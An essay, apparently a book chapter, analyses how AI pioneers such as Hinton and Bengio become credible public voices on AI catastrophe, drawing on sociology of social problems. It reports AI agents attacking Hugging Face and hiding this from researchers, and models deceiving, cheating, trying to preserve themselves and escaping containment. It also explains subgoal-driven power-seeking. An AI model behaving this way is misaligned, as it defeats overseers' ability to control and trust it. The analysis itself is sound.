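# AI pioneers, departing employees and company founders as public voices on AI catastrophe

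## How sociologists study the people who raise an alarm

Some of the best-known warnings that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe come from people who helped to build it. They use "catastrophe" to mean human extinction, a permanent loss of human control, or mass death. None of these has happened, so nobody can assess the warnings by inspecting the damage. Most people cannot follow the technical arguments, so their judgment depends a good deal on who is speaking.

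Three kinds of speaker get most of the attention. Pioneers are scientists whose early research made today's AI systems possible, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who worked on neural networks (programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections between many simple units). Departing employees have left companies that build advanced AI and speak publicly about the danger. Sitting founders, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, warn about advanced AI while still running companies that build it.

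Hinton and Bengio hold the Turing Award, which the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, gives each year for lasting contributions to computer science. Journalists often call it the Nobel Prize of computing. The companies are the frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable AI models. Their staff collect huge amounts of text and other data, run a learning program over it on many thousands of specialised chips, test and adjust the resulting model, and sell access to it. Some employees work with models the public has not yet seen, which is one reason people listen when they leave.

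People raised alarms about other dangers long before AI existed, and sociologists have spent half a century studying how they do it and why some succeed.

### Claims before conditions

Best and Harris (2013), in *Making Sense of Social Problems*, explain the trouble with the obvious definition of a social problem as a condition that harms a large number of people. Whether a large number means one thousand or a hundred thousand, which harms count, and who decides are matters of judgement that measurement alone cannot settle. The definition is even harder to apply to AI catastrophe, because the harm lies in the future and people disagree about whether it will happen.

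The American sociologist Herbert Blumer argued in a 1971 article, *Social Problems as Collective Behavior*, that a condition becomes a social problem when a society comes to define it as one. A complaint can stall at any of the five stages he identified in that process: the problem emerges, it gains legitimacy, people mobilise around it, officials form a plan, and the people who carry out the plan change it.

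In *Constructing Social Problems*, first published in 1977, Spector and Kitsuse (2001) turned this way of thinking into a research programme. They began from the complaint that there had never been a sociology of social problems. In an interview published as *What use is social problems theory?* (Caniglia and Recchi, 2018), Malcolm Spector recalled that other writers had been saying since the 1920s that social problems are what people think they are, but they kept falling back into more conventional kinds of study. Spector and John Kitsuse kept to the idea and studied only the complaints people make and the responses to them. Sociologists call this approach social constructionism.

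Schneider (2018), in *Spector and Kitsuse's 'Radical' Theory of Social Problems, Forty Years On*, describes the theory's central move as a turn from the validity of a claim to its viability. The researcher asks whether and how people keep a claim going over time, and leaves aside whether it is accurate. Spector and Kitsuse called the condition that a claim describes "putative", roughly "supposed", which let them discuss it without vouching for it.

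Best and Harris illustrate the approach with public drunkenness. Some communities have thought it normal, even healthy, while others have called it a sin, a crime or an illness. Each label implies its own cause and remedy. If drunkenness is a sin, the cause may be temptation and the remedy prayer. If it is a crime, the remedy may be prison, and if it is an illness, treatment. Before a community can apply any of these labels, somebody has to notice the drinking, find it troubling and tell other people. Spector observed that many troublesome behaviours have been labelled first as sins, then as crimes, then as diseases. Constructionists ask who pushed for each change and why it took hold when it did.

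### Who speaks, who listens and who repeats

Suppose a physician tells a town council that the people lying drunk in the market square are ill, and that the town should pay for treatment instead of cells. The physician has made a claim, which is a public statement that some condition is troubling and that something should be done about it. *Reflections on Constructing Social Problems* (Miller, 2018) summarizes the view that people construct a problem as a putative condition that justifies a response. The physician is the claims-maker, the person or group who makes a claim and tries to get others to accept it. The audience is everyone whose acceptance might matter, including the councillors, the taxpayers, and the police chief, who would prefer to keep the cells.

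Best and Harris state explicitly that the word "claim" implies neither belief nor disbelief, so applying it to the physician's statement does not cast doubt on it. People tend to treat what an official or a scientist says as information, and to reserve words like "mistake" and "lie" for speakers who have less authority or with whom they disagree. Using "claim" for every statement treats all speakers alike during the analysis. A Turing Award winner's statement that AI could kill everyone is a claim, and so is the reply that it will not.

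In *Social Problems*, Joel Best describes how the media, the general public, policymakers and the workers who carry out a policy each rework the claims that reach them. He calls the claims-maker's original statement the primary claim and the news media's version of it the secondary claim. The physician may speak for twenty minutes, with figures and reservations, but the local paper prints "Drink is a disease, says doctor" above a photograph of a man asleep on a bench, and most of the town reads only the headline. Journalists can likewise report that a scientist predicted the end of the world when the scientist gave a wide range of probabilities for an AI catastrophe. Anyone judging whether the scientist is right has to find the primary claim.

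The claim may also change as people respond to it. Spector suggested that people may first complain that nobody is doing anything and, once officials act, complain that they are doing the wrong thing. If the council opens a clinic, the physician might then say that it is too small or that the police should not be running it.

*Rethinking Constructionist Agency* (2003) objects to the picture of the claims-maker used so far, as a bystander who points at a problem from outside, because claims-makers are themselves implicated in the conditions they describe and are audiences as well as speakers. The objection fits AI unusually well. A physician who warns about drink can stand apart from the trade, but a brewer who told the town council that beer was ruining the town could not. The councillors would have to decide whether brewing it made the speaker more or less believable. They might reasonably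 think that a brewer knows what goes into the beer, but they might also wonder what the brewer hoped to gain, perhaps a licensing law that would close the smaller breweries. Pioneers, departing employees and founders are all closer to the brewer than to the physician, though they differ a good deal in how much they still earn from AI.

### The hierarchy of credibility

A council that hears from a physician and a drunkard about public drunkenness will give the physician's word more weight, even though the drunkard has more experience of it. The American sociologist Howard Becker called this tendency the *hierarchy of credibility* in his 1967 article "Whose Side Are We On?". According to the reference entry for the term, people see those at the top of an organisation or a society as more credible than those at the bottom, and the people at the very bottom often have no voice at all.

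The ranking does not always hold. In *Which side was Becker on?*, a close reading of the article, Hammersley points out that Becker distinguished two situations. In a non-political situation, hardly anybody openly contests the ranking. Subordinates may disagree privately, but they have not organised, and people still assume that those at the top know best. In a political situation, subordinates have organised and made their view public. No ranking is then generally accepted, and charges of bias can come from either side.

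Becker also saw that rank is relative, since a prison administrator who outranks the inmates has superiors too. A researcher who resigns from a frontier AI lab ranked below its chief executive, so the company can respond from a position of higher rank. But newspaper readers rank the same researcher well above almost anyone else who might talk about AI, simply for having worked there. Founders rank near the top both within the company and with the public. A pioneer's Turing Award confers a rank that no company can take away, which probably helps explain why Hinton kept his audience after leaving his employer.

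High rank brings some advantages that have nothing to do with knowledge. People who move in the same social circles as the media's gatekeepers, or who can pay a public relations manager who does, can spread their claims more easily, as Christensen (2019) notes in *Look Away*. Best and Harris mention the actor George Clooney, who helped draw American attention to rape and genocide in Darfur. His fame brought listeners, but the evidence had to come from elsewhere. Conversely, Schneider points out in *The Challenges of Conceptualizing Social Problems* that many harmful conditions have lasted a long time with no record of public complaint, partly because the people who suffered them could not speak or nobody listened when they did. The attention a danger receives is therefore a poor guide to its size, and can be too great or too small.

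### Two meanings of "insider"

In Best's work on social problems, insider claims-makers have ready access to policymakers and publicity. Outsiders lack both, and may have to stage a protest or sit-in to attract reporters. Knowt's *Claimsmakers, Social Movements, and Framing*, a set of student notes, gives the National Rifle Association and AARP, the American association for older people, as examples of insiders, and college student organisations as examples of outsiders.

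In arguments about AI, "insider" usually means a person who has helped build advanced AI or has worked at a company that builds it, rather than a person with political access, as in Best's sense. A lobbyist for AARP can get a meeting with a senator but may never have seen anyone train a model, while a junior engineer who quits a frontier lab and posts a warning on a personal website may not know anyone in government. Sitting founders usually have both technical involvement and access, so when one of them testifies, it is hard to tell which of the two a legislator is responding to. From here on, "insider" means a person who has helped build AI or worked at a lab, and Best's sense is called "access".

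### Leaving truth out, and letting it back in

As a matter of method, constructionists set aside whether a claim is true. Critics have often read this as denying that anything is true, a reading Schneider rejects. Spector and Kitsuse separated the study of organised crime from the study of organised crime as a social problem, but they never told sociologists to stop studying crime. Similarly, one researcher can study how a physician persuaded a council that heavy drinking is an illness while others investigate whether it is one.

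In 1985 Steve Woolgar and Dorothy Pawluch published a critique showing that constructionists kept slipping facts about conditions into their explanations. For example, a researcher might write that drinking in a town stayed the same while people stopped calling it a sin and began calling it an illness, and conclude that something other than the drinking must explain the change, perhaps the rising prestige of doctors. That conclusion depends on a claim about how much people drank, which the researcher has exempted from the neutrality applied to everyone else's claims. Woolgar and Pawluch called this ontological gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to suit oneself.

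Schneider admits to having made the same mistake. Spector told Caniglia and Recchi that he had a sinking feeling as he read the critique, because he thought he and Kitsuse would have to find another line of work. The feeling lifted on the last page, where Woolgar and Pawluch called the fault unavoidable. Best took a less strict position, called contextual constructionism, which lets a researcher refer with some care to facts about the condition. Schneider thinks this defeats the purpose, because it brings back the sort of reasonable compromise that Spector and Kitsuse had rejected.

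The strict version of constructionism cannot be enough for someone deciding how much to fear AI. It can explain how a warning gained an audience, but it was never meant for judging whether that audience should have been worried. Best and Harris accept that a person may go on to decide that one claims-maker is more reliable than another, but that person has then stepped outside the constructionist framework, or at least brought something into it from outside.

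This step does no harm if sociologists notice they are taking it. The problem arises when someone mistakes an explanation of why people believed something for a judgment of whether it is true. Spector warned young researchers that telling the story of how people came to define a problem shifts the moral discourse around it. Describing an alarm as something people built up can sound like saying it had no basis. An account of why the public believed Hinton that covers his prize, his resignation and his newspaper interviews can read like a debunking even if it contains no evidence about AI.

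Becker wrote in 1967, in a passage Hammersley quotes, that when we trace an argument to the interests of the person who made it, "we have still not proved it false". Nor have we proved it true. If the councillors discover that the physician hopes to run the new clinic, they have a reason to check the figures, but they have learned nothing about what alcohol does to the liver. Medical training, however, makes a statement about illness more likely to be correct, because physicians have seen many patients and have found out, often enough, when they were wrong. Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, so it is much less clear what experience of building AI adds to a prediction of one. We can therefore ask why people believed the pioneers, the departing employees and the founders, and whether what made them believable also makes them likely to be right.

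## Scientific eminence: Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google

Geoffrey Hinton spent decades on an approach to AI that most researchers expected to fail, and it became the basis of today's systems. In the early 1980s, AI researchers usually tried to encode knowledge as rules and symbols, but Hinton wanted a neural network to learn it from examples. The journalist Robert Wright interviewed him in 1983, and in an excerpt from the book *The God Test*, Wright (2026) remembers him as an enthusiastic advocate for an unorthodox research programme.

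In 1986 Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams published a paper that made a training method called backpropagation widely known. The network makes a guess, and the program measures how far it is from the right answer. The program then works backwards through the network to find how much each connection contributed to the error, adjusts each one slightly, and moves on to the next example. In the same year Hinton proposed a way for a network to predict the next word in a sequence. CBS News, in *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, calls this the foundational concept behind large language models, the systems that run chatbots such as ChatGPT. In a 2018 lecture, which Wright quotes, Hinton said that it works much better to start such a network with no linguistic knowledge, and that it ends up with plenty of knowledge that people did not put in.

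In 2012 a network that Hinton built with two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Google bought their company the next year for $44 million, according to Fortune (2023). Hinton worked at Google part-time for a decade and became a vice president and engineering fellow. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun.

In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, the host of a New Yorker radio programme asks why Hinton matters so much. The magazine's Joshua Rothman replies that Hinton kept working on the technology when nobody thought it would work, and was proved right. Being right when nearly everyone disagreed is a better credential than a prize alone, but Hinton earned it on only one question, whether neural networks would work. Wright is not sure that even Hinton saw in 1983 what they would eventually be able to do.

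### The resignation and the fears

Hinton told Google in the spring of 2023 that he was leaving. On 27 April he spoke by phone with Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company, and on 1 May the New York Times first reported his departure. Metz (2023), in *'The Godfather of A.I.' Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead*, reported that Hinton had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit. Over the next few days Hinton also spoke to the BBC, CNN, Reuters and MIT Technology Review, and gave a talk at a technology conference.

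Hinton described several kinds of danger. Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* (2023) lists convincing fake images as the immediate one, then lost jobs and, further off, the end of humanity if AI systems learn to write code without human involvement. He also feared that what he called bad actors might use AI to manipulate elections or start violence, a danger that would exist even if AI systems followed instructions exactly.

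In AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia*, Hinton traces the threat to humanity itself to subgoals, the interim steps that a system works out for itself to carry out a task. By early 2023 hobbyists had linked chatbots to other programs so that the chatbots could string simple tasks together. A system that plans this way may find that more control over its surroundings helps with almost any task, and so seek control although nobody asked it to. If it is also cleverer than the people in charge, they may be unable to take control back. Hinton told interviewers that he knew of no case in which less intelligent things controlled more intelligent ones, according to The Decoder (2023).

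The worry about subgoals was old, but Hinton's estimate of the time left had changed. He had thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even longer. "Obviously, I no longer think that," he told the Times, as reproduced by TechPowerUp. He told MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his views.

Hinton explained his reasoning by comparing brains with digital computers. For most of his career he had assumed that the brain learned better than any artificial network, and therefore that making networks more brainlike would improve them. In 2023 he came to suspect that digital systems already had the better way of learning, and he offered two arguments for this.

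One difference between neural networks and people is that copies of a network can share what they learn directly. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections. Engineers can put identical weights on thousands of machines, let each copy learn from different material, and then combine the changes so that every copy gains what the others learned. Hinton told the BBC that it was as if 10,000 people automatically knew whatever any one of them had found out. People cannot do this because no two brains have the same wiring. A physicist has to explain what she knows to her students in words, which takes years, and they forget some of it.

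Hinton's other argument was about size. He estimated that the human brain has about 100 trillion connections and that the largest language models of the time had a trillion at most. Yet GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, seemed to him to contain hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person has. If a network can hold that much more with a hundredth of the connections, it may have a better way of storing knowledge in them.

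The copying argument seems stronger, since it describes something engineers actually do. The size comparison is weaker for two reasons. GPT-4 was trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, which might explain how much it knew even if its learning method was no better than the brain's. A brain also uses many of its connections for seeing, moving and other things that a chatbot does not do. In 2023, Hinton told the BBC that GPT-4 eclipsed a person in general knowledge "by a long way" but was not as good at reasoning, as Fortune (2023) reported. He also said that, as far as he could tell, the machines were not yet more intelligent than people. Both arguments concern how capable AI might become, and neither shows what a very capable system would try to do.

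Hinton could have learned all of this without working at Google. GPT-4 came from a competitor, and anyone could pay to use it.

### What the newspapers made of it

In Joel Best's terms, Hinton's interviews and posts contain the primary claim and the press coverage contains the secondary one. The two differed within hours. Hinton had told the Times that a part of him regretted his life's work, and had added "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have". Fortune dropped the "part" and reported the same day that he regretted the work he had devoted his life to. An AI newsletter headlined the story *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets*.

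Accounts of his motive also differed. Popular Science's *'Godfather of AI' quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* said he left to criticise more freely the industry he helped create. The IET, the British engineers' institution, observed that many people assumed he had resigned in protest at Google. Hinton objected on Twitter the same day, writing that Metz's article implied he had left to criticise Google, when he had actually left to talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google". He added that "Google has acted very responsibly."

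Hinton also told the BBC that, at 75, it was time to retire. Sara Brown, writing for the MIT Sloan School of Management, reports that he left partly because of his age and partly because he had changed his mind about digital intelligence. He wanted to discuss safety without worrying about Google's business, and told MIT Technology Review, "As long as I'm paid by Google, I can't do that," according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs*. He also had some good things to say about Google, and thought people would find them more credible if he no longer worked there.

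Hinton expected people to discount an employee's praise of Google, so he left partly to make his praise more credible. His silence as an employee would also have been hard to interpret, since nobody could have known whether he approved of Google's products or was being polite.

Hinton's praise for Google had limits. The Decoder reports that he thought the company had behaved as responsibly as possible within a capitalist system but ultimately answered to its shareholders. Hypebeast's *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google* cites the Times interview, in which Hinton considered Google a "proper steward" of AI until 2022, when Microsoft's use of OpenAI's technology threatened its search business. He criticized competition between companies but did not accuse Google of wrongdoing.

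Some outlets got the reason right. CBS News' *"Godfather of artificial intelligence" leaves Google* reported that he left to talk about the technology's potential dangers, and DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reported his denial the next day. But the other version fits a familiar story of an employee who discovers something terrible and quits. One expert told the Science Media Centre, which supplies journalists with scientists' comments, that it was easy to think Hinton was leaving because he had "seen something scary". Much later, GZERO Media's *The human cost of AI, with Geoffrey Hinton* described him as a whistleblower, although a whistleblower normally exposes an employer's wrongdoing, and Hinton had said that Google behaved well.

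If a vice president quit over something he saw inside the company, his resignation would suggest that there was a problem there. Hinton quit at 75 to speak freely about systems that everyone can try, so his resignation suggests that he is sincere, but his case has to rest on his arguments or his reputation.

### The "godfather of AI"

Most people who read about the resignation had probably never heard of Hinton. Journalists called him the "godfather of AI" in headlines, and still do. The phrase lets readers see at once that he was there near the beginning and that others in the field look up to him, without having to learn what backpropagation is.

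The phrase also implies a family responsibility. A godfather is partly responsible for how the child turns out, so a reader who sees the label half expects remorse before reading the first quotation. Journalists have reinforced this expectation with historical comparisons. Fortune (2023) likened Hinton's call for governments not to build battlefield robots to J. Robert Oppenheimer's warnings about nuclear weapons, and Fortune (2024) added Albert Einstein and Alfred Nobel, the inventor of dynamite. These comparisons make his warning seem somewhat better supported than it is, because the bomb had already destroyed two cities by the time Oppenheimer became known for his warnings, and Hinton can point to no comparable demonstration.

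The label "godfather of AI" is historically imprecise. Researchers were already using the term "artificial intelligence" in 1956, when Hinton was eight, and for decades most of them worked on methods he rejected. Writers also call all three winners of the 2018 Turing Award godfathers of AI. Readers who see Hinton called "the" godfather may not realize that there are others, or that one of them, LeCun, thinks the fear of AI domination is mistaken.

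The audience apparently judged Hinton by his closeness to the technology, since rank in general does not explain the attention he got. Associated Press' *'Godfather of AI' leaves Google, warns of tech's dangers* (2023) noted that sounding alarms about AI had become a popular pastime, taken up by the industrialist Elon Musk, the linguist Noam Chomsky and the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger, among others. All three were far more famous than Hinton, and on Howard Becker's hierarchy of credibility, a former secretary of state should outrank a professor. Yet according to the article, the concerns attracting "particular attention" were those of insiders in AI research.

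This is a reporter's impression, not a measurement, and Musk doesn't fit it neatly because he had helped found OpenAI. Still, ranking speakers this way is sensible if the people closest to a technology know most about where it is going.

### The argument from eminence

Kennedy (2026), in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, puts the case for believing Hinton as a question. People call him a doomer, she writes, "but why wouldn't you listen to a man who's devoted his life" to understanding how AI works? Spelled out, the argument runs:

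1. Hinton understands these systems as well as anyone does.
2. Whoever understands a technology best can best judge its dangers.
3. Hinton judges the danger of AI to be grave.
4. So the rest of us should judge it to be grave too.

Premise 1, about Hinton's understanding, is fairly safe. The engineers who trained GPT-4 knew more about that model, but few people know more than Hinton about how neural networks learn. But the premise only compares him with other people. Fortune reported in 2024 that much of his worry comes from his belief that humanity knows frighteningly little about AI. If he is right, a person can understand these systems as well as anyone and still not understand them very well.

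Premise 3 is true, but a reader also needs to know how grave Hinton thinks the danger is. GZERO Media describes him as warning that AI will "eventually destroy humanity itself". On BBC radio in December 2024, he gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI would lead to human extinction within thirty years. That risk is appalling and would justify a great deal of effort to avoid it, but he still thought extinction within that time much less likely than not.

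The argument depends most on premise 2, that whoever understands a technology best can best judge its dangers. This is plausible for bridges, because engineers have built many and some have fallen, so the engineer who designed one can say what load will bring it down. The danger from AI depends on how learning algorithms behave, which Hinton knows about, but also on what companies build, what governments allow and how people defend themselves. A career in neural networks helps much less with judging those. Whether people who build a technology are good at foreseeing its effects is an empirical question, and Hinton's 2016 forecast about AI replacing radiologists is part of the evidence.

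Hinton gave reasons and does not ask anyone to rely on premise 2. A person who can follow his argument about copying weights can accept or reject it without knowing who made it. Most newspaper readers will not do that, if only for lack of time. They instead trust that his eminence is a good substitute for the reasons.

### A Nobel Prize and a shorter deadline

In October 2024 Hinton and the physicist John Hopfield won the Nobel Prize in Physics for work that Callaway (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton*, describes as foundational in enabling modern machine learning. Hinton told CBS News that he used to dream of winning a Nobel for explaining the brain, but that he never managed to explain it.

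The Nobel Prize added a little to the already strong case that Hinton understands neural networks. The committee was honouring his discoveries and took no position on his forecasts. The prize raised his standing with the public, since journalists no longer had to explain that the Turing Award was like a Nobel. It also led people to ask him about a wider range of subjects. In Callaway's interview, published in June 2026, Hinton called the state of American science dire and blamed the Trump administration. He knows universities well enough to have an informed view, but his prizes were not for work on science policy.

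Hinton has described the danger in much the same way since 2023, but his proposed remedies have changed. At first he said he was not sure there was a solution, and he called a pause in AI development "utterly unrealistic", as Fortune (2023) reported. He told CNN that if the United States stopped, China would not. He wanted companies to keep developing AI while putting comparable resources into making it safe.

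By April 2025, Hinton was comparing AI to a tiger cub. In an interview covered in *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub* (Nolan, 2025), he said that the cub is charming now, but people should worry unless they can be sure it won't turn on them when it grows up. Later that year, he proposed that engineers build something like maternal instincts into AI, so that "we are the babies, and the AI is the mother" (Zhao, 2025). He argued that a system that cared about people in this way would keep its values even if it could rewrite its own code, because most mothers would never switch off their instincts if they had the choice. His view had changed since 2023, when he could think of no case of the less intelligent controlling the more intelligent, as a baby does when it cries for its mother. The proposal describes the outcome he wants but leaves open how anyone would train a machine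 to have these instincts.

In 2026 Hinton turned his attention to legislation. On 16 September he spoke at a private Senate briefing that Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, had announced the week before. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports that he told journalists afterwards that Congress might have only one year left to impose safety measures. He wanted independent evaluators to test models on the government's behalf, and compared this to the way the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checks medicines. He thought regulation should work like a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes. *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (The News International, 2026) reports that he told CNN an emergency off switch would not hold up in the long run.

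Hinton also had more evidence than in 2023, when subgoals were mostly a prediction. He could now cite a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). Someone had told the agents to find a way to exploit a software flaw. Hinton said they worked out how to collaborate and conspired to hide what they did from the researchers. The incident supports his claim that a system will pursue a goal it was given by taking steps nobody intended. That support doesn't depend on who cites the incident, but it falls far short of showing that AI could cause human extinction.

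Hinton thinks that more intelligence could reduce some of the danger. He imagines an AI told to cut carbon dioxide. A moderately clever one concludes that it should get rid of people, while a really clever one realises that the request was for people's sake. But he worries that the cleverer system would often take control anyway, because that is how to get things done.

In a podcast interview on 6 October, which the Chinese business site Huxiu summarised in *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), Hinton said there were one or two years left to prepare. He described giving GPT an idea for an algorithm that he'd had thirty years earlier. Within minutes, he said, it designed the experiment, ran the code and reported back, which would once have taken a week. The briefing had left him slightly more hopeful about politicians, though he pointed out that the senators who chose to attend were those already worried about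 AI.

Hinton's deadline for regulation is hard to check because it may pass without anything visible happening. If Congress acts late and no disaster follows, both Hinton and his critics could say they were right. His old estimate was that machines would overtake people in 30 to 50 years, and observers could at least argue about whether that had happened when the time came.

In November he and Arthur Mensch of the French AI company Mistral briefed European Union leaders at their first AI summit, in Dublin (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit*). The next day's Irish Examiner headlined his warning that humanity could be "toast" if it cannot control AI (Burne, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' warns humanity could be 'toast'*). The same month he told Kennedy that there was a "significant chance" of AI exterminating mankind, and that people were not putting nearly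 enough effort into preventing it.

Kennedy describes Hinton as firmly among those who want to slow AI down quickly, but the words she quotes are more tentative. He asks whether one should join a company like Anthropic in the hope that the more careful developer gets there first, or "just try and slow everything down anyway". In September he had called the labs' own proposals for a slowdown better than nothing but not good enough. He has clearly become more open to slowing down since 2023, and he no longer treats China as a decisive objection, as he once seemed to. He told Kennedy that he was not convinced by Anthropic's argument for pressing on, which is that China might otherwise get there first.

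## A public change of mind: Yoshua Bengio

When Geoffrey Hinton changed his mind about how soon machines would overtake people, most of the coverage focused on his leaving Google. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him, had advised Microsoft and worked with IBM, but he was a professor at the Université de Montréal both before and after he changed his mind. Reporters sought him out in 2023 because he no longer believed that his field was on a good course.

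Such a change is often called a conversion, a word with religious roots. People who wanted to join a Puritan church had to tell the congregation how they had been transformed, as Lyons, Hasell and colleagues note in *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change*. Snow and Machalek (1983), in *The Convert as a Social Type*, complained that researchers studied the causes of conversion without explaining how to recognise a convert.

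A conversion here means publicly rejecting a belief one has stated or acted on in favor of an incompatible one. It differs from resigning or whistleblowing, because people can resign without changing their beliefs, and a whistleblower may never have thought well of the employer. Bengio neither resigned nor disclosed a secret, and he changed his mind mainly because of a product anyone could try.

### ChatGPT as the turning point

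Bengio gives the fullest account of the change in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay he posted in August 2023. He had begun research in 1986, hoping that a few simple principles might explain intelligence. He later worked on attention, a technique that lets a network give more weight to the parts of its input that matter most. Today's large language models depend on it. For most of those years he did not think about harmful uses of the work, because the systems he trained were so far from human abilities.

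Bengio helped produce the Montreal Declaration, a 2018 statement of principles for responsible AI, and led an international working group on responsible AI from 2020 to 2022. He also read a draft of *Human Compatible*, the 2019 book in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that people could lose control of an AI whose aims differed from theirs. Bengio followed the argument but thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, and he continued to feel good about his research. By his own account, he had known the argument for about four years before he acted on it.

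When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its mistakes and found some. Within a month or two, he was more impressed by its abilities than reassured by its flaws. It had largely mastered language, which he had not expected, and it usually at least appeared to reason. GPT-4 was better still, probably because of more computing power and more or better training rather than any new principle. Bengio had thought that AI still lacked deliberate reasoning, and he had spent over two years on a new way to provide it. If scale had closed part of that gap and research like his might close the rest, human-level AI could be near.

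In 2023 Bengio cut his forecast for human-level intelligence to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence. *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, another of his posts that year, gave the same range as a 95 per cent interval, but for superhuman intelligence. The discrepancy is small, but it suggests that the figures are rounded judgements, not calculations. The range runs from 2028 to 2043, so the forecast could still prove too early or too late.

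He then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. According to *One of A.I.'s 3 'godfathers' says he has regrets* (Pringle, 2023), his signature was the first on that spring's open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development. In May he signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

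Bengio's FAQ is a dialogue with someone who sees no reason to worry. He begins by saying he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". One objection is that nobody could have written safety rules for aeroplanes before the Wright brothers flew. He replies that he used to think exactly like this.

He also offers readers a way to work out the risk for themselves, by putting a probability on each of four statements, assuming that no relevant regulation arrives:

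- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company can afford.
- B: if so, someone will tell such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- C: if so, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously at odds with human aims.
- D: if B or C happens, existing defences will still protect us.

The risk of catastrophe is then roughly

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

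The term in square brackets is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. It treats them as independent, which probably overstates the risk a little, since carelessness that leads to one also makes the other more likely. If a reader chooses 50 per cent for A, 40 for B, 50 for C and 80 for D, the answer is 7 per cent. If the same reader raises D, the chance that the defences work, to 98 per cent, the answer falls to 0.7 per cent. Someone can therefore agree with Bengio about how fast AI is advancing and still reach an estimate of the danger that differs from his by a factor of ten. He warns that answering well takes expertise in several fields besides AI.

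### "Lost"

On 31 May 2023 the BBC published an interview with Bengio under the headline "AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio feels 'lost' over life's work". Fortune reported on the interview the same day and quoted him as telling the BBC, "You could say I feel lost. But you have to keep going". In his August essay, Bengio wrote that the BBC's headline was a statement he had never made, "not to the BBC nor to any other media".

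By Bengio's account, he had said the situation was emotionally challenging for people in the field, especially those who, like him, had built a career and an identity around doing something useful. He meant that he was working out whether his research still fitted his values.

The denial is hard to reconcile with the quotation. They could both be accurate if he used the word "lost" but did not apply it to his life's work, though that is a guess. Either way, the secondhand claim was simpler than the original, as it had been with Hinton's "part" regret four weeks earlier. The claim that Bengio felt lost over his life's work makes it sound as if he was warning people out of despair. He was distressed, and wrote that on some days he wished he could brush the thoughts away. But he had also given reasons, which readers who saw only the headline could not weigh.

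### LawZero and the appeal to lab staff

Bengio has since chaired the International AI Safety Report, an annual review of the evidence on what advanced AI can do and what could go wrong. LawZero, a non-profit laboratory he founded, announced its launch on 3 June 2025 (LawZero, 2025). In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio wrote that he had set it up in response to evidence that frontier models were deceiving, cheating, hacking and trying to preserve themselves. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025), the laboratory started with about $30 million from donors including the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy linked to the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt.

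The laboratory's main project is Scientist AI. Most companies are building agents that pursue goals, but a Scientist AI would only understand the world and answer questions about it truthfully, giving probabilities where it was unsure. Bengio argues that it would have no reason to deceive anyone because it would have no goals, and that engineers could use it to check what companies' agents were about to do.

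In January 2026 Bengio told Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, that this research had raised his optimism "by a big margin". Three years earlier he had felt desperate and "had no notion of how we could fix the problem". He was now very confident that people could build AI systems without hidden goals.

Bengio had this idea before he became optimistic. In the 2023 FAQ he was already "quite confident" that an AI with no goals could be both superhuman and safe, but he saw two difficulties. Nobody yet knew how to build such a system reliably, and someone could easily wrap a program around it that used its answers to pursue goals, as hobbyists had done with ChatGPT. LawZero's work concerns the first. He looks to laws and institutions to deal with the second, and in 2026 he still told Goldman that even a safe method could do harm in the wrong hands.

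By September he sounded much more alarmed. AFP (2026) quoted him in a headline on the 16th as saying "We're losing control". A week later he addressed the UN Security Council, where Sam Altman and Dario Amodei also spoke. He said AI agents from leading companies had escaped their containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide cheating. *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* lists three global threats: misuse by people such as terrorists, the concentration of power, and loss of control. He wanted governments to license frontier AI and require liability insurance. He also wanted developers to show independent experts that a system was safe before training it and again before releasing it.

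He also told the Council that he understood why many people suspected the companies' warnings were a marketing stunt, but that many independent experts had confirmed how the agents behaved.

Bengio's alarm is consistent with the optimism he expressed in January. He told the Council he was still confident that people could create AI that stays under control, but he worries that the companies are racing to build a different kind of AI.

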